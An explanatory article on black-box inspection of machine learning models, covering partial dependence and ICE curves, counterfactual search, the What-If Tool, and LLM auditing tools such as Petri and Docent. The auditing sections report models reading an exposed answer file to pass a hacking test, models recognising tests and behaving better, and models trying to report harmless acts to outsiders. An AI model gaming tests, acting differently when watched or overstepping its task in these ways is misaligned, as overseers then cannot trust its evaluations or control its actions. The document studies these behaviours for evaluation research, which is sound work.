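# Interpreting machine learning models from their inputs and outputs: visual black-box inspection and why it works for any model

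## What black-box inspection is and why it works for any model

Black-box inspection is the study of a machine learning model through its inputs and outputs alone, without reading its code or parameters. An analyst gives the model chosen inputs, records the outputs and shows how the two are related, usually in a chart. Some analysts work this way because the model's owner will not give them access to its internals. Others could get access but would learn little from it, because a single prediction from a neural network can take millions of multiplications. According to the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, a person has no chance of following them from input to output.

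In black-box inspection, a trained model is treated as a function f. It takes an item x, a complete input such as a loan application, and returns an outcome f(x), such as the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. An item's features are the parts that can vary, such as income, existing debt and the number of late payments. Training determines f. A program starts with a formula that has many adjustable numbers, called weights. It compares the formula's outcomes with the known results of past loans and changes the weights until the errors shrink. Some models, such as decision trees, have no weights. Training a decision tree means choosing a sequence of yes-or-no questions ("is income above 30,000?") that leads each applicant to a prediction.

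Black-box access means only that someone can send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the internal computations. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the terms from security and software testing. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, liken black-box access to crash-testing a car; an auditor with the weights can also inspect every component. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

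Researchers define grey-box access, which lies between black-box and white-box access, in different ways. Casper and colleagues, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), use the term for a partial view of a model's internals, such as the activity of some neurons or the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records, but to none of the model's internals.

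### Three ways of observing a model

Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016) introduced the scheme that organises this subject in a short workshop paper, *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*. They separated charts of a model's structure, such as a drawing of a decision tree, from charts of its behaviour, and named three ways to observe behaviour. An invented loan model can illustrate each way.

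The user makes up an input, called a probe, and sees what the model predicts for it. For example, a model might give an applicant with an income of 40,000 and two late payments a repayment probability of 0.62, and give the same applicant with no late payments a probability of 0.71.

A partial dependence curve shows how the average predicted outcome changes as one feature varies across its range. For example, a user might set every applicant's income to 20,000, then to 40,000, then to 60,000, and get average predictions of 0.48, 0.61 and 0.66. The curve through those points rises and then flattens.

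A single display can relate many features to the model's output. If the average applicant scores 0.55 and this one scores 0.62, a bar chart could divide the difference of 0.07 into a share for each feature, called an attribution: +0.15 for income, +0.01 for debt and −0.09 for late payments.

The items can come from the training data, from data held back for testing, or from the user's imagination. Krause and colleagues thought simulated items especially promising, and their system Prospector let a user invent a patient by dragging sliders and see how the predicted risk changed. Prospector also drew single-feature curves. The analysts expected risk to rise with blood glucose, but the curve dipped at the average glucose value. A histogram under the curve showed that most patients had exactly that value. Whoever prepared the data had filled in missing measurements with the average, so patients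 with average glucose usually hadn't been measured at all. Finding this fault required knowing how the data had been prepared, but not looking inside the model.

Class Signatures, an example of the many-feature mode, works on features that are either present or absent, such as hospital patients' medications. It keeps the patients to whom the model gives a clearly high or low score, clusters them by their medications, and shows the percentage of patients in each cluster who take each drug. Clustering helps separate groups of patients who may get the same prediction for different reasons, which a single ranking of features would blend together.

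Krause and colleagues concluded from these two systems that a model's readability depends on how it is presented to people and is not determined by the training method. Rules count as a readable kind of model, but nobody can read thousands of them, and a chart may clearly show the behaviour of a neural network, which counts as unreadable. An organisation could therefore keep its most accurate model and inspect it. This conclusion challenges a common belief in the field, which Krause and colleagues trace to the statistician Leo Breiman, that models people can understand predict less well than models they cannot. They suggested that this trade-off may be "a false dichotomy", but conceded that they could not refute it and described their own support as "initial anecdotal evidence".

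Querying a model does not change it, so inspection cannot lower its accuracy. It is still unclear whether a person learns as much from charts of a complicated model as from reading a simple one. The two demonstrations, both by the systems' own designers, do not measure this.

### Why the same procedure runs on any model

These methods are called model-agnostic, meaning that they work unchanged on any kind of model, because of where the model enters the procedure. In *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*, Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019) broke down the best-known methods and found the same four stages in each. For the income curve, the stages are as follows.

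1. Sampling: choose 100 loan applications from the data.
2. Intervention: overwrite the income in all 100 with 40,000 and leave the other features alone.
3. Prediction: send the 100 altered applications to the model and record 100 outcomes.
4. Aggregation: average the outcomes to get one point of the curve, then repeat from the second stage with another income.

The model is used only in the third stage, where it returns a value f(x) for each input. Sampling and intervention operate on data, and aggregation operates on a list of numbers. The procedure doesn't use weights, layers or branches, so it works for anything that returns an outcome for an item, including a formula on paper or a committee of loan officers. Scholbeck and colleagues apply this description even to LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a small readable model to the black box's outputs on similar items. They count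 that fitting as a form of aggregation.

Black-box inspection has several practical advantages, for which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made the early case in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. A team can choose whatever model predicts best and explain it differently to a statistician and a layperson. It can also switch to a better model and keep using the same kinds of charts, whereas a team that has learned to read the coefficients of a linear regression must learn a new method if it moves to a list of rules. Cen and Alur add that regulators benefit too, because an auditor need not devise a new test each time a developer changes the architecture.

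Comparison is perhaps the most useful of these gains. A tree and a linear formula have no parts in common to compare, but both have outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, showed this with two classifiers that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. One was a logistic regression, a weighted sum over single words. The other was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sentence in order, and it worked on lists of numbers that no reader could interpret. Given the sentence "This is not bad.", LIME produced a bar chart for each classifier, showing weights on the same four words. For the LSTM, both "not" and "bad" received positive weight. The two words made the sentence positive only in combination, which a chart with one bar per word cannot show.

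Ribeiro and colleagues also listed drawbacks. A very flexible model may use the same feature differently for different items, so explanations of single predictions can contradict each other and the model as a whole may be hard to understand. A black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands an exact explanation. They also saw reason to prefer a simple model on a few well-chosen features when it predicts equally well.

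### Identical outputs, identical pictures

Black-box methods work for any model because they use only its inputs and outputs. For the same reason, they cannot distinguish models that return the same outputs for the queried items through different mechanisms. If a procedure queries the items x₁ to xₘ, it calculates the chart from the m numbers f(x₁) to f(xₘ), so any model that returns the same numbers produces the same chart. This holds even when the analyst chooses each query based on earlier answers, because the same answers lead to the same next query.

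Two networks can compute the same function through different intermediate values. Suppose one network doubles its input and then triples the result, while another triples first and then doubles. Given 5, the first network's intermediate value is 10 and the second's is 15, but both return 30. Networks that learn from data can also differ in this way. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) proves for two-layer linear networks that one function can arise from different hidden-layer representations.

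Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compare two networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour. Running either network on all the coordinates produces a picture of its complete input-output behaviour, and both produce the same skull. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from conventional training towards that image. Plotting each internal neuron as an image shows that the networks are built very differently. The evolved network comes close to handling each regularity of the skull once, in one place, while the conventionally trained network splits it into redundant and entangled pieces. No chart of outputs could show this difference. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove a similar result for a pair of networks that no number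 of input-output trials can tell apart, although recordings from one internal unit can.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the analyst wants to know. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) require every attribution method to give the same attributions for functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks whose outputs agree on all inputs. They call this property implementation invariance. They argue that credit for an output should go to the input features and should not shift with accidents of training. Someone who wants to know how a network computes its answer instead needs a method that can tell functionally equivalent networks apart.

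This principle needs two qualifications. First, the explanation must use the same settings for both models, which *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) states as a precondition of its invariance proof. For a chart, that means the same sampled items, altered values and random draws. Second, the models must agree on every item the procedure sends them, including altered ones. Two loan models might agree on all real applicants but differ on a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of employment. If the intervention stage creates such an applicant, the charts can differ.

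### What the inputs and outputs must be like

Black-box inspection works for any model only under certain conditions. The most obvious is that the models share an input format, since a procedure that overwrites income needs a model that accepts income. Cen and Alur similarly note that an audit carries over to a new architecture only if the types of input and output stay consistent. The model must also stay the same while the analyst queries it. This is a concern for systems behind a company's interface, and Charnock and colleagues list continued access to one fixed version as a requirement for independent replication.

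The features being varied must mean something to people. Readers can interpret a curve for income, but not one for the 212th number in a neural network's encoding of a sentence. The varied features can differ from the ones the model uses internally. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, delete whole words from a sentence or blank out patches of neighbouring pixels in an image, and the model's own preprocessing turns the altered input into numbers. The analyst therefore chooses the units used in the explanation, and effects that do not correspond to those words or patches will be hard to see.

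Last, the outcome must be something one can plot, ideally a probability. Many deployed systems return only a label, such as "approve" or "refuse", which makes the plot coarser and can mislead. Suppose four applicants have repayment probabilities of 0.30, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.70, and a system approves anyone above 0.50. If a higher income adds 0.06 to each probability, the average rises from about 0.48 to 0.54, while approvals jump from one in four to three in four. Charts of the two results would both be correct, but the approval chart reflects how many applicants happened to be near the threshold. For a single applicant, a label-only curve is a step that shows where the decision flips but not how close it was elsewhere. In the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the *partial_dependence* function uses a classifier's probabilities or, if there are none, its raw decision score. It has no setting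 for bare labels, so a user who has only labels must first code them as 0 and 1.

A language model can produce a different text each time it gets the same prompt. Cen and Alur's definition covers this by letting f map an input to a probability distribution over outputs. To plot the results, the analyst must sample several texts for each prompt and give each text a number, such as a toxicity score, or 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. Each prompt's average score is then the outcome.

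Sampling adds noise. If a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, an estimate from 20 responses has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and one from 2,000 responses about 1 point. A five-point gap between two prompts is therefore clear with 2,000 responses per prompt but lost in the noise with 20. Charnock and colleagues note that access to the model's log-probabilities, the logarithms of the chances it assigns to possible outputs, reduces this variance, but they classify such access as grey-box. The boundary is partly convention, because a loan model's ordinary output is a probability, while a language model uses its probabilities to generate the text that users see. Scoring is a second source of error. If another model supplies the toxicity scores, the chart reflects both models, and a quirk of the scorer looks the same as a quirk of the model under study.

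### Methods that only appear to be model-agnostic

Some methods describe only a model's input-output behaviour but still cannot run on black-box access. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, is a clear example. It moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as an all-black image, to the item of interest. Along the way it adds up the gradient, which is how steeply the outcome responds to each feature. The gradient depends only on f, so networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. But computing it normally requires running the network's internal calculations backwards, which an outside user cannot do.

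Someone who can only query a model can approximate its gradient by moving each feature slightly up and slightly down, which takes two queries per feature. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, one gradient takes 20,000 queries. Integrated gradients evaluates between 20 and 300 gradients per image, so it would need 400,000 to 6 million queries. Integrated gradients also fails on some models, such as random forests. A random forest's output is an average over many decision trees and changes in steps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists, and every feature would receive an attribution of zero.

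SHAP, a popular library that computes a kind of attribution known as Shapley values, has a milder and less visible form of the same dependence. It is advertised as explaining "any machine learning model or python function", and some of its algorithms only call the model. Others are written for trees, linear models or deep networks, and by default SHAP picks an algorithm to suit the model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains why both kinds exist: exact computation takes time exponential in the number of features, and the model-agnostic estimators are more flexible but subject to random error.

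In scikit-learn, the choice of method can change the chart. The "brute" method works for any model but is slow. With 1,000 items and the default grid of up to 100 values, one curve can take 100,000 predictions. The faster "recursion" method uses the branches of certain tree models, and the default setting selects it whenever possible. For classifiers, recursion always returns the raw decision score. If a user keeps the defaults and plots a logistic regression beside a gradient-boosted classifier, which adds up many small trees, the chart therefore shows probabilities for the regression and raw scores for the trees. In the documentation's example, the boosted model returns −4.52 and 4.52, which cannot be probabilities. Setting the method to "brute" and the response to probabilities puts both models on the same scale.

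In these cases the internals give a faster way to compute a quantity that f alone defines. For linear regression, *Methods Overview* points out that multiplying each coefficient by its feature value, and subtracting the average of that product over the data, gives the Shapley values exactly. Other measures are defined in terms of the internals. Gini importance ranks features by how much the splits inside a forest's trees rely on them, so it has no meaning for a neural network. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through a network's layers, and Sundararajan and colleagues show that both can assign different attributions to networks that give the same output for every input. Even Prospector, whose curves and sliders need only queries, also lets users sort features by the model's own weights where the model provides them.

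## Probing a model with chosen items

In the simplest form of inspection, an analyst picks an item, reads the model's outcome, edits the item, sends it again and compares the two outcomes. The analyst then repeats the process and usually bases the next edit on the result. If a loan model refuses an applicant who earns 40,000 and approves the same applicant at 50,000, the analyst knows that income matters for this person and roughly where the decision changes.

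Real and edited items support different conclusions. A real item often comes with a known result, such as whether the applicant repaid, so the analyst can use it to find out whether the model was wrong. But two real applicants usually differ in many features, so the analyst cannot attribute the difference in their scores to any one of them. An edited item differs from the original only where the analyst changed it. If the model always returns the same output for the same input, any difference in output must come from the edit. This comparison shows only how the model behaves. Deleting two late payments from a record may raise the score, but nobody can check whether the higher score is right because the edited applicant does not exist.

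Invented items can test cases that the data lacks, such as a retired applicant with no credit history. They show what the model would do if such a person applied, but not how often that will happen. Both edited and invented items can be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the data, and training does not ensure that the model handles such items sensibly.

### The What-If Tool

Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) built a graphical interface for this loop at Google and described it in *The What-If Tool*. The user supplies a dataset and a trained model, or just a Python function that returns predictions. One panel shows each item as a dot, and the user can position and colour the dots by any feature, by the model's score or by whether the prediction was correct. The user can click a dot to edit the item's feature values, then run the model again to see the new score and how much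 it rose or fell.

Wexler and colleagues' running example uses US census records and two models, a neural network and a linear classifier, that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. With two models loaded, the tool plots one model's score against the other's. Records on which the models agree lie near the diagonal, so an analyst can find disagreements by selecting points far from it. The researchers chose a person whom the linear model placed in the high-income group but the network, with a score of 0.336, did not. This person had reported a capital gain of $3,411. When the researchers raised the gain to $20,000 and ran the network again, the score rose to 0.991.

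For any selected item, the tool's second main function finds the most similar real item that received a different prediction. Here that was a slightly younger person who worked longer hours and had a capital gain of zero. This comparison cast doubt on the earlier suggestion that the network gives higher scores for larger capital gains, but it could not isolate the effect of the gain because the person also differed in age and hours. A partial dependence curve showed that the network gives higher scores to people with no gains or large gains than to people with small ones. About 90% of the records have a gain of zero. The linear model multiplies the gain by one fixed weight, so it cannot represent such a dip.

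Wexler and colleagues call the similar item a counterfactual. Elsewhere the word usually means an altered version of the original item that receives a different outcome. An advantage of using a real item is that it describes a person who exists, but in a small dataset the nearest one may not be very similar to the original.

Finding the most similar item requires a measure of distance. For a numeric feature, the tool divides the difference between the two items by the feature's standard deviation, so if ages have a standard deviation of 14 years, a gap of 7 years counts as 0.5. For a categorical feature, the distance is 0 if the values match; otherwise, it is the probability that two items drawn from the dataset would share a value for that feature. The tool then combines these distances by adding them up (the L1 norm) or by taking the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm).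 L1 is the default because non-experts find it more intuitive.

Under the categorical rule, a mismatch on a feature with two equally common values adds 0.5 to the distance, while a mismatch on a feature with 1,000 equally common values adds only 0.001. The nearest counterfactual will therefore readily differ in a feature such as an identity number. Students who used the tool on a model of police searches found that, apart from date and time, many nearest counterfactuals differed only in the officer's ID. Their model did give those pairs different predictions, but the distance rule probably helped make them the nearest counterfactuals.

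### Searching for the smallest change

A program can also construct a counterfactual instead of looking for one among real items. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. A refused applicant might learn that the bank would have granted the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. The applicant can use this to check the data for errors, contest the decision or plan a new application, without understanding how the model works.

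To find such a statement, Wachter and colleagues look for an item x′ that is close to the original item x but receives a chosen outcome y′. They solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target outcome, and the second, d, is the distance from the original item. The number λ sets the balance between them. The program starts from a random x′, adjusts it to make the sum small, then raises λ and adjusts again, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several starting points, because a search can get stuck at an x′ that is better than its immediate neighbours but not the best overall. The different end points can also give the user several alternatives to choose from.

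An invented loan model shows what such a search returns. With income and debt in thousands, its score is

z = −4 + 0.05 × income + 1 (if a home owner) − 0.04 × debt

The model approves when z is at least 0 and reports a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The analyst cannot see the formula. An applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 20 and no home scores −4 + 3 − 0.8 = −1.8, which is a probability of about 0.14. Several changes would bring the score up to 0:

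| Change | Income | Home owner | Debt | z | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | no | 20 | −1.8 | refuse |
| 36 more income | 96 | no | 20 | 0 | approve |
| A home and 16 more income | 76 | yes | 20 | 0 | approve |
| A home and no debt | 60 | yes | 0 | 0 | approve |
| No debt | 60 | no | 0 | −1.0 | refuse |

Which of the first two successful changes is nearer depends on the distance measure. In this model, owning a home is worth as much as 20 of income, so the home route is nearer whenever the measure counts becoming a home owner as less than 20 of income. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of 30. Under the What-If Tool's rule, raising income by 36 is a distance of 36/30, or 1.20. The home route raises income by only 16, which is a distance of 0.53, but the mismatch on home ownership adds to it. If half the applicants in the dataset own homes, the mismatch adds 0.5 and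 the home route is nearer, at 1.03. If only one in five do, it adds 0.68 and the income route is slightly nearer, at 1.20 against 1.21. The advice the same applicant gets from the same model therefore depends on how many other people in the data own homes.

A poorly chosen distance measure can give absurd answers. If the search treats home ownership as an ordinary number and minimises the sum of squared changes, the result is to own about 1.8 homes and earn 90 more a year. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. They searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. Race is coded as 0 or 1 in the data, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, minimising the squared distance still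 gave one student a grade-point average of 8.4 and another −1.6. Grade-point averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so changes that were large for a grade-point average added little to the distance.

For this reason they recommend dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a value from the feature's median, and adding up the results. Extreme values affect this deviation less than they affect the standard deviation. Minimizing a sum of absolute changes also tends to alter only a few features, whereas minimizing a sum of squares spreads small changes across all of them. With this measure, one student's explanation changed only the exam score, from 39 to 34. The formula needs an adjustment when more than half the applicants share one value for a feature, as with home ownership in most datasets, because the median absolute deviation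 is then zero and the formula divides by zero.

For both black students in the example, the nearest counterfactual changed their race to white as well as raising their exam score. This is evidence that the network's predictions for them depend on race. For the three white students, it changed only the exam score, although the same network produced all five predictions. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a feature can therefore affect a model's predictions even when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. In the loan example, the advice is only to earn 36 more, even though every 1,000 of debt lowers the score.

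A counterfactual also doesn't predict what would happen if someone acted on it. The method changes features one by one as if they were independent, which Wachter and colleagues defend partly because an accurate causal model would be hard to build and explain. If an applicant followed the home route by taking out a mortgage of 150, and the model counted mortgages as debt, their score would fall from −1.8 to −6.0.

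For images, the same search produces adversarial examples, in which a change too small to notice gives the picture an entirely different label. Wachter and colleagues suggested that these altered images lie slightly outside the space of real ones. They concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could describe that space better.

### Searching with queries alone

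Computing these explanations may require access to the model's internals, even though the people who receive them never see inside it. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, an optimiser common in training neural networks, which follows the gradient of the objective. Estimating that gradient from queries fails if the system returns only "approve" or "refuse", because almost every small change to a feature leaves the label unchanged.

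For one feature, a simple alternative is to keep halving an interval. The loan model refuses the applicant at an income of 60,000 and approves at 120,000. It refuses at 90,000 and approves at 105,000, and after six halvings the analyst knows the threshold to within 1,000. The search takes eight queries and uses only labels. It assumes that the decision changes only once in the interval, so it could miss a second threshold on the census network, whose score falls and then rises as capital gains grow.

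Growing Spheres, an algorithm from *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017), extends the idea to many features. It generates random items around the original in every direction, moving further out until one receives a different label. It then undoes any changes that aren't needed to keep the new label. On the loan model, the first step might find an approved applicant with an income of 100 and a debt of 17. Restoring the debt to 20 leaves the score at 0.2, still an approval, so the algorithm drops that change. Restoring the income would bring back the refusal, so it keeps the raise of 40, slightly more than the necessary 36. Random search gives approximate answers, and the number of queries usually grows quickly with the number of features.

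Growing Spheres can also propose people who could not exist. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) adapts it to reduce this risk. A separate network trained on the data compresses each item into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an item. The search samples lists near the original item's list, turns them back into items and sends those to the classifier, so its proposals should resemble the training data. *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (2021) describes two other approaches. CERTIFAI uses a genetic algorithm, while FACE looks for short paths from the original item to the counterfactual, weighted by the density of the data along them.

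### From edited sentences to AI-written probes

An analyst can probe a language model in the same way, by changing a word in the prompt and comparing the responses. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) presents a browser interface for doing this, where users can edit sentences by hand or have the tool generate counterfactual ones. Its case studies include altering sentences to test a sentiment classifier and measuring gender bias in models that identify whom a pronoun refers to.

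These tasks have short outputs that are easy to compare, but chatbots write paragraphs, and reading hundreds of pairs of answers takes a long time. *LLM Comparator* (2024) starts from automatic side-by-side evaluation, in which one language model rates the answers of two others to the same prompts. The tool helps developers see when and why one model did better and how the answers differ qualitatively.

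People still supplied most of the prompts in those systems. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Petri, in which a language model writes the prompts. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains Petri, and its *Petri Concepts* describes how a test runs. The researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. An auditor model turns it into a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools. The target, the model under study, sees only what the auditor sends it. When the conversation ends, a judge model scores the transcript.

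In one seed, the auditor plays someone at the start of a manic episode. It might say that it has been awake for two days and wants to empty its savings and drive to Nevada. If the target urges caution, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip instead. Only the auditor keeps a record of the discarded branch. This is the same edit-and-compare loop used with loan applications, but the comparison is less controlled because the auditor can change several things at once when it rewrites a message.

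Researchers can also use Petri to vary one factor at a time and compare the results. In one such test, Anthropic placed models as agents in fictional companies, gave them routine tasks and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files, to see whether the models would report it to outsiders. Models tried to report less often when they had less autonomy, when the company's leaders were not complicit and when the wrongdoing was less serious. Some tried to report even harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that the models may be following familiar story patterns more than weighing harm. Test cases like these are worth inventing because ordinary records would hardly ever contain them.

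Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, works on transcripts that already exist, especially those of AI agents that run commands and use tools. According to *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), ten runs on each of 100 tasks can produce millions of tokens of text. Docent uses language models to summarise transcripts, search them for a behaviour that the user describes in plain words and cluster the results. The user can also edit a transcript and rerun the agent from the edited point.

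In one case, Claude refused to plagiarise a short story after an error message revealed a file path containing "harmful_tools". When Meng and colleagues renamed the folder "tools", Claude no longer refused. In another case, Claude solved a hacking exercise by reading the answer in a file the test's builders had left exposed. With the answer removed, it failed in all ten re-runs. Repeating the test matters because a single re-run could differ by chance.

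Transluce has since handed more of the analysis to AI. *Analysis Plans* describes a process in which a coding agent writes a script of database queries and "reading" steps, and a language model carries out each reading step on one transcript or on a set of earlier results. People can inspect the script, ask for changes and require their approval before the reading steps run. One standard plan finds tasks on which a new model does worse than an old one and compares a failed run with successful runs on the same task. This serves the same purpose as the What-If Tool's scatterplot of two models, but for behaviour that can't be reduced to a score.

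### Reading the transcripts and the scores

Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* describes two views of each conversation in Petri's viewer. The target view shows exactly what the target saw. The auditor view adds the auditor's reasoning and actions, including rollbacks, and the viewer displays each abandoned branch. The judge's scores, from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deception, appear beside the transcript. The judge also writes a justification that cites messages by number, so a reader who doubts a score can go straight to the passage behind it. *Transect* (2026) similarly turns each long agent run into a navigable account of the agent's activities, with links to the source.

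A reader needs these links because a score can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the target. The auditor may have failed to set up a coherent scenario, or the conversation may have kept repeating itself. Petri therefore has the judge rate the audit as well, and Meridian Labs advises users to check those ratings first.

The target may also recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), rewritten seeds and a filter for implausible auditor messages together cut the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 47%. The changes also made the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some targets overlooked them, so a lower score could mean that the test had failed to measure what it was meant to. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured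 how well Petri transcripts could pass for real use. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the success rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which targets cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the less realistic audits.

Even an accurate score means little on its own, because it depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose 20 of 100 scenarios offer a chance to deceive, and a model deceives in half of them, for a rate of 10%. Replacing 20 of the other scenarios with similar temptations would double the rate without any change in the model. Anthropic calls this mix largely arbitrary and treats its scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models on the same set of scenarios. Such comparisons also require the same scoring instructions.

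Judges also make errors, and raw agreement with people understates them when most transcripts are harmless. If a judge and a person each flag 10% of transcripts at random, they will still agree on 82% of them. Statisticians correct for this with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on three benchmarks and found that raw agreement exceeded the corrected figure by 33 to 41 percentage points for every model. Some judges moved as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, so a judge's performance on one task doesn't reliably predict its performance on the next. The models showed almost no preference for longer answers, a bias that was large in 2023.

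Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Petri 2.0* used models from three companies to score each transcript. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats correlated errors between judges as a separate part of reliability, alongside accuracy and sensitivity to the order of the answers. Petri users can look for disagreements by running a second judge on stored transcripts, without repeating the conversations.

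The surest check is to compare the judge's answers with people's on the specific question being asked. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) did this for scanners, programs that look for a particular problem in a transcript, often by asking a language model. The scanners generally flagged the transcripts that human graders considered worse, but the scanner for tool failures barely distinguished good transcripts from bad ones when run on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An average over all the scanners would have hidden this. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* tells analysts to read some transcripts by hand before designing a scanner, and to test its results against human labels afterwards, with several labellers if the question is subjective. Some questions don't need a judge. One of the example scanners in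 *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) matches the text of the error message to find commands that the agent tried but that were not installed.

### Who chooses the probes

People tend to choose tests that confirm what they already believe. Suppose an analyst suspects that the invented loan model approves everyone with an income of at least 100. The analyst takes the earlier applicant, with a debt of 20 and no home, and tries incomes of 100, 120 and 150. The model approves all three, so the rule looks right. But the model refuses an applicant with an income of 100 and a debt of 40, and it approves a home owner with an income of 80 and a debt of 20. The analyst missed both cases by varying only the income and never trying one below 100. A chart of these probes would have made the mistaken rule more convincing.

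A tester can try every combination of values on a model with three features. Ten incomes, ten debts and two kinds of housing make 200 probes. But twenty features with ten values each make 10²⁰ combinations, and prompts have no fixed list of features to combine. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023) therefore aims for breadth instead of completeness. It notes that testers tend to explore ideas opportunistically, close to where they started. Its tool, Weaver, repeatedly queries a language model for concepts related to the topic, maps them and recommends a varied selection. The tester still writes the test cases, but has a wider range of concepts to draw on.

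A search algorithm can leave even less of the choice of items to the analyst. The students with the police data had not planned to examine the officers' IDs, but the nearest counterfactuals led them to do so. A broad search of transcripts can also turn up things the analyst had not planned to look for. Meng and colleagues used Docent to check whether an agent had ever done anything irrelevant to its task. They found runs in which GPT-4o got stuck on a problem and began to write gibberish about "chestnut facts", a phrase nobody would have thought to search for.

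Automated selection introduces its own biases, though. A distance rule favours some features over others, a language model's map of concepts reflects what that model has learned, and Anthropic acknowledges that using current AI systems as auditors limits what Petri can find. People still write the seeds, and Anthropic advises them to try drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and to discard drafts that produce little of interest. This is sensible for finding problems, but it fills the test set with situations that have already produced notable behaviour in some model. A random sample of real items does not depend on anyone's expectations and can be used to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, but it will usually miss rare behaviour.

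## Plotting one feature against the outcome

Probing shows how a model treats one applicant at a few incomes. A partial dependence curve, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, shows how it treats income across a whole dataset. Each point is the model's average outcome when every applicant has the same income, v:

PD(v) = (1/N) × [f(v, c₁) + f(v, c₂) + … + f(v, c_N)]

Here N is the number of applicants, and cᵢ is everything in applicant i's record except income. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each applicant, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, instead of averaging the N outcomes. Partial dependence is the average of these curves.

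The invented loan model from the previous section can illustrate both. For three applicants, with income and debt in thousands, its repayment probabilities are:

| Applicant | Income 60 | Income 100 | Income 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No home, debt 20 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Home owner, debt 20 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| No home, debt 45 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

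Each of the first three rows is an ICE curve, and the last row is the partial dependence curve.

The shape of the curves depends on which outcome is plotted. The curves in the table are not parallel, because raising income from 60 to 100 adds 0.41, 0.46 and 0.25 to the three probabilities. But the model calculates each probability from a score, and the same increase in income adds 2 to every applicant's score, so curves of the score would be parallel. An analyst who sees income raise some applicants' probabilities more than others' should check whether the difference remains on the score scale before concluding that the model treats them differently.

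### Averages that hide interactions

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose a model computes f = x₁x₂, and x₂ is −1 for half the items and +1 for the other half. Setting x₁ to v in every item makes half the outcomes −v and half v. Their average is 0 for every v, so the partial dependence curve is flat. The ICE curves are straight lines, half sloping up and half down. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that x₁ has no effect, although it affects every item.

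Trained models can behave in the same way. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 data points in which the outcome rose or fell by 5 for each unit increase in one feature, depending on the sign of another. They trained a boosted tree model on the data. Its partial dependence curve was nearly flat, while its ICE curves formed an X.

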